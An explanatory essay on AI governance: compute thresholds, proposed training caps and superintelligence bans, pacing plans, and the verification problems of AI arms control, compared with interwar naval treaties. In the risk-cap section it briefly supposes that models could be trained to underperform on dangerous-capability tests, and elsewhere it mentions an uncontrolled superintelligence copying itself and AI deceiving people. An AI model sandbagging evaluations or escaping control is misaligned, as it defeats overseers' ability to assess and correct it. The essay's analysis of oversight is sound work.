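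Regulators also have to decide which computing to count. There is no agreed standard, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on selected data. The EU and California both count fine-tuning, and the EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. Biden's order was unclear about fine-tuning. A model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> of fine-tuning would therefore be above the EU threshold, although many published lists would show it below.

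Anyone can fine-tune a model whose developer has released it openly, so some rules and proposals set separate compute thresholds for fine-tuning. The vetoed California bill would have treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally make a company that modifies a model responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the American order to start counting fine-tuning at 15 per cent of the original training compute, about the point at which they found that it measurably improved general performance.

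Compute is harder to count when models are distilled. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If only the student's own training counts, a very capable model can have a low total. Harned notes that the Act would not cover a teacher that never went on sale in Europe, though the Commission could still classify the student by testing what it can do. New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025, which also covered some models distilled from larger ones. The state later agreed to follow California's approach more closely. Companies distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, and would often do so without any threshold, so a distilled model below the line is not in itself a sign of avoidance.

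Developers have also moved some of their computing out of training. Since late 2024 the leading models have worked through long chains of reasoning before they answer. This takes a great deal of compute each time somebody uses them but adds nothing to the training total. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists this among the reasons pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. The shift resembles both superpowers' putting more warheads on a fixed number of launchers, but developers made it because it improved their models. OpenAI released its first such model almost a year before the EU's duties began.

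Better algorithms loosen a fixed threshold as well. The article by Pistillo and colleagues cites estimates that improvements in algorithms have been worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. Over the three years to the end of 2026 that would be four doublings, so 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would now produce a model as capable as one that took

$$2^4 \times 10^{25} = 1.6 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

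at the end of 2023, which is more than three times the compute of the largest model of that year. A developer that stayed just under the European line throughout could therefore have kept improving its models quickly.

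## Proposed caps on AI and the race to reach them, 2023–2026

The thresholds in force in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers who train large models but do not forbid the training. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed bans. Some want to cap training compute at a level that many existing models exceed. Others want to ban only superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

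### Caps on training compute

Campaigners first proposed a cap at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), recalls that the Future of Life Institute asked that month for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, describes one of their few points of agreement, that governments would ban "frontier" models, for example those that took more compute than GPT-4, and permit smaller ones. That ceiling meant a headroom ratio of 1 for OpenAI, which is a freeze, while nearly every other developer had a ratio above 1 and could have kept building until it caught up.

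In November 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed a much lower ceiling. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would have to submit the code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The table compares the cap with some existing models, using Scher and colleagues' figures for the first two and Epoch AI's lists and other outside estimates for the rest.

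| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Cap ÷ that compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.2 |
| Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.02 |
| Two largest listed in April 2025 | above 10<sup>26</sup> | below 0.01 |

The developers of the largest models would have to cut their next run by more than 99 per cent. Companies have published little about the size of their 2026 models, but any larger run would require an even larger cut.

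Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. The treaty did set such a limit for capital ships, but its limit for cruisers was two and a half times the size of a typical cruiser.

The draft's definitions also close some gaps in the current thresholds. They count fine-tuning as training and count each operation at least once, however few bits it uses. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in mid-2025, and nobody can recall those that developers have released openly. The draft therefore limits further training of older models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

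To keep anyone from training in secret, it would require owners to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. To reach the cap at full speed, they would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

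or two years. They would reach the 10<sup>22</sup> line in about a week.

### How better methods loosen a cap

A fixed cap loosens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If so, a run at the cap *t* years after the treaty starts can do what a run of

$$10^{24} \times 3^{t} \text{ FLOP}$$

could do on the first day. The next table compares that rate with the slower one that Pistillo and his colleagues cite, a doubling every nine months.

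| Years after the start | Equivalent run with first-day methods, threefold a year | Equivalent run, doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

At the faster rate, lawful models would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and pass Gemini Ultra in less than four years. After a little over four years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which nobody has to report, would achieve as much as a forbidden run did at the start.

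A recent example fits these rates. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour, 2026), a position paper for the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost fell about 590-fold in roughly seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, although cheaper chips account for part of the drop.

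Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

A cap could slow this progress, because researchers often test new methods in large experiments, but would not stop it. A training cap also leaves developers free to get more from each permitted model by letting it reason for longer.

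Scher and colleagues offer two answers. The first is to move the limits. A technical body would test models trained within the cap, and if they proved too capable its director could lower the cap at once, for thirty days. After that the change would lapse unless the United States and China both approved it. To keep ability constant at the threefold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in three years. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to

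$$\frac{16}{3^3} \approx 0.6$$

of a chip, and inspectors would soon be looking at home computers. Each government could also block each reduction. Brezhnev refused to reopen the Vladivostok number in 1977, and this treaty would need its parties to reopen the number every year or so.

Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research itself. The treaty would cover work that greatly improves general-purpose training, spreads training across scattered computers or produces better AI chips. Some of this work would continue under monitoring and some would stop. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. They think these restrictions are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, track their jobs and protect whistleblowers.

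That plan quickly became dated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it did not seem obvious that running existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, AI models were writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). A regime that tracks human researchers could miss AI systems doing the same work on chips whose use the treaty permits. Inspectors would have to monitor what models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than spotting a new training run.

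### When the cap should rise

Most people who propose a cap do not want it to be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments should decide to raise one. It assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a compute cap but some other states have not. Finke judges each possible condition for raising the cap by whether it tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell when developers have met it, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties used something similar.

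Finke considers the first of these the most important, and it is the hardest to achieve. Companies that want to build larger models would work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose. For example, if the condition were a long period without serious AI accidents, a few years without one under a low cap would reveal little about the safety of larger models, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

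A fixed expiry date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but it is not tied to the level of danger. Developers confident that governments will not renew a cap can spend its last years preparing for it to end. Japan did this in the 1930s, scheduling many warships for completion in 1937, just after the London totals lapsed.

AI developers could prepare on a larger scale. Goldstein reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022. Suppose that growth slowed to a doubling each year and that methods became three times more efficient each year, with no limits on chips or research. After five years the industry could put

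$$2^5 \times 3^5 \approx 7{,}800$$

times as much effective compute into training each month as on the day the cap began. If the cap then simply disappeared, the next models could be an enormous step beyond the last ones. Finke prefers a series of gradual increases.

The paper recommends a first phase of five years, in which a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end the treaty. A state could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder of a frontier data centre has taken. Scher and colleagues want a treaty with no end date and twelve months' notice, during which a departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

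Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. That treaty is weak evidence for omitting the clause, since any party could end it with two years' notice, and Japan did.

### A ban on superintelligence alone

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for governments to forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

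The statement contains no number, so nobody can calculate a headroom ratio for it. But it leaves room to build, because no existing system fits the description. Taken literally, it would allow a model that beat every human at most cognitive tasks, as long as people were still better at a substantial number of the others.

Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks the statement leaves this room on purpose. He reads it as a narrow request not to build anything that might plausibly be superintelligence, and says it does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. Many of its loudest critics, he says, do not expect superintelligence within a few years. If they are right, he argues, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect developers in that time.

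Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, expected the opposite. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said he did not see how existing research could continue in practice if developers first had to prove that superintelligence was safe. He also thought enforcing such a ban would require a global body with dangerous power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on an aim before they design the enforcement, and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that campaigners opposed child labour before anyone had defined it in law.

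Ball and Mowshowitz were in effect imagining different ceilings. A ban on only finished superintelligence would let developers continue until they had nearly built it, while a ban on every step that might lead there would stop much of today's work. The statement does not specify which kind of ban, and its signatories probably disagree.

### Racing to the edge

If the ban covered only finished superintelligence, companies and governments might race to build systems just short of it, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. Those systems would be the most powerful that anybody could openly own, and a state that stopped well below the line could look second-rate, as a navy with 7,000-ton cruisers did in the 1920s. States at the edge would not be equally safe, because a government with plenty of chips might cross the line within weeks. A rival's approach to the edge would therefore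 look like preparation to cross.

Nobody has tested this argument, but the lawyer Katalina Hernandez makes a related point about companies in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). She compares AI developers with multinationals that avoid as much tax as they can without committing evasion. If the penalty is a fine, she expects companies to treat it as a business cost and their lawyers to look for grey areas in the rules.

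Supporters of the narrow ban can answer that a race that stops short of superintelligence is much better than one that reaches it. Leahy and Alfour think the worst risks are concentrated in superintelligence itself. They want an international ban on it, with monitoring and regulation of the chips, techniques and current systems that could lead to it. Without monitoring, nobody would notice how close a rival had come. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because they think such systems could lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to control.

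A second answer is that the companies are already racing. Leahy and Alfour note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly said they are building superintelligence, so the ban would lower their goal rather than raise it. An enforced ban would also remove the largest prize, being first to build superintelligence, and leave only the profit and power from lawful systems. Some of the money now spent on the race might then go elsewhere.

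This second answer is convincing for the leading companies because their plans came before any ban, so a later race to the limit would not show that the ban had caused it. It is less convincing for governments and smaller developers that have no such plans now. The United States and Japan might have built large cruisers without the treaty, but it gave all five navies the same size to copy. An international ban might similarly give slower states a standard for what a first-rank power should own.

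A ceiling can become a target only if people know where it is. Admirals could build to a 10,000-ton limit, but the word "superintelligence" doesn't give engineers a specific target. Regulators would eventually have to replace the word with a test, and developers would then work to that test. Hernandez wants regulators to prohibit precisely defined abilities, such as replicating without human help or systematically deceiving people. Otherwise, she warns, policymakers will fall back on compute caps. She models her proposal on arms control, including the rule against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

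That rule is an awkward choice, because it also led to export missiles with announced ranges of 280 and 290 kilometres. Precise limits are easier to enforce than vague ones, but they also make it easier to build something just under the limit. For AI, the safer remedy is probably to set the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a model at 99 per cent of it does little harm. Hernandez warns, however, that governments will dismiss a ban that looks too restrictive.

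### How far the comparison with ships holds

A compute cap closely resembles a tonnage limit. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, much as naval designers could estimate a ship's weight. The designers of *Pensacola* were wrong by about 9 per cent, and the navy learned the true weight once the ship was afloat.

Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute rather than ability because, they argue, nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. A developer aiming just below superintelligence could therefore land well above it. Cautious companies would leave a wide margin, but those under pressure from a rival might not, and could break the ban by accident.

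Models below the limit also earn money. Taxpayers had to fund cruisers, and for years Congress and the British Treasury would not pay for all the ships the London treaty allowed. Military planners have to weigh such costs against the chance that a rival will build. If customers pay for a near-limit model, its net cost may be zero or less, so building it is worthwhile even when the rival is unlikely to build up to the limit. Developers would probably use a generous allowance much faster than the navies did. They would do so even without fear of a rival, so it would be hard to prove that the limit had pushed them.

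The most serious difference is the time available to respond to a violation. Italy and Japan built cruisers 10 per cent or more over the limit, and the other navies had years to react. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave no time. A single developer could also copy the finished model onto other computers in hours. Arms control has usually relied on discovering violations and then responding, but a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent the first one.

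### Caps that move

In the summer of 2026 several groups proposed limits that would slow AI development instead of stopping it at a fixed level. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The same month, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

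AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with options the United States could adopt alone. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. A company that used the safety share for ordinary research would have to give the results to its competitors.

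Another option is to limit which models companies can use for AI research. For example, no model could help with that work until nine months after its training ended. Better training methods would make a fixed FLOP limit obsolete, but not this cap, which would rise as older models became eligible. The cap would also keep the newest models out of the research that produces their successors, where the authors expect progress to become dangerously fast. Companies would probably hurry to finish training strong models, because the nine-month wait starts when training ends.

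The authors' preferred option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with full access to each company would estimate the chance that its work causes an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that maximum for 17 months would together produce a risk of

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 40 \text{ per cent}$$

These numbers are only an illustration. In the example, the assessors put the risk of a full-speed race at 75 per cent, so the limit would be an improvement. The paper acknowledges that 1 per cent a month is enormously high by aviation standards.

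Companies can also raise their risk to the maximum allowed. A company whose work carried a risk of 0.3 per cent a month would be allowed to more than triple it, and its managers could point out that rivals were using the whole allowance. The authors partly welcome this, since they want companies to go faster when it is safe. Much then depends on the assessors. The authors expect companies to press them for low estimates, and perhaps to train models to do badly on tests of dangerous ability. They think auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and having other AI systems review the company's research.

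### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, a co-author of the 2021 study that doubted whether American restraint had ever led Moscow to hold back, thinks none of these proposals can work between rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies break it. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from any treaty that slows the leader. As precedents they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's poor treaty record.

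They also say that AI is poorly suited to being counted, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and have the United States and its allies move as fast as possible.

They are right about the leader. Finke uses an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones. A cap at the level of the best American models would stop American developers from advancing while Chinese developers caught up, just as a ban in 2023 on models above GPT-4 would have favoured OpenAI's rivals.

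Their view of verification is harder to reconcile with their remedy, export controls. They cite smuggling through Singapore and Chinese entities renting restricted chips over the internet as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty. But export controls depend on tracking the same chips, with less help from the receiving country than under a treaty. The Soviet record is also more mixed than they suggest. Moscow scrapped old launchers under SALT I, though late, and the American charge that it was breaking the 150-kiloton test limit was probably wrong.

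In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, takes verification more seriously and still finds it difficult. He considers an agreement that is weaker than a cap, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but could go on building.

Daley first warns that evidence of compliance also contains secrets. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same facts would show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Inspecting a missile silo would reveal much less, because a silo has only one use.

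The second warning is that better monitoring technology also improves spying. AI tools could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements, even years after the data was collected. Governments would then release less information, leaving more doubt about compliance.

Daley's third warning is that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Neither number followed from seismology, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as a fatal flaw. Demands for more access would revive the fear of spying and restart the cycle.

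Daley still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring, because they need many chips and a lot of power and can be detected before the model is finished. But if monitors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they are too late to stop it. Daley wants checks during training, an agreed procedure for rapid challenges, and monitoring systems that reveal only whether a run complies. Scientists from both countries could test such systems before the governments negotiate. Similar joint work on monitoring nuclear tests took two decades.

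### What the governments might trade

Neither the United States nor China was close to accepting a cap when these proposals appeared. Dodge and Hochberg describe Washington as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they regard as an attempt to set the rules itself. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the passage containing both descriptions, but the two governments had published their plans.

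AI companies have also asked for limits that bind their rivals. According to Goldstein, Anthropic called in June 2026 for leading laboratories in several countries to be able to slow down together and verify that the others had done so. The company conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued in secret might take the lead. Goldstein notes that Anthropic never mentions China in its discussion of a slowdown.

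The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* starts from China's interests instead. The United States would stop using export controls to hold back Chinese AI, and both countries would agree to pace development. If China banned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, it could buy chips on the same terms as American companies. The paper accepts that China might catch up or even take the lead, and describes parity as a likely condition of any agreement.

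American senators insisted on equal numbers in the 1970s because the Soviet Union had more launchers. In AI, the United States is ahead, so equal limits would require it to give up an advantage. The Institute for Progress makes a more modest proposal. It recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.
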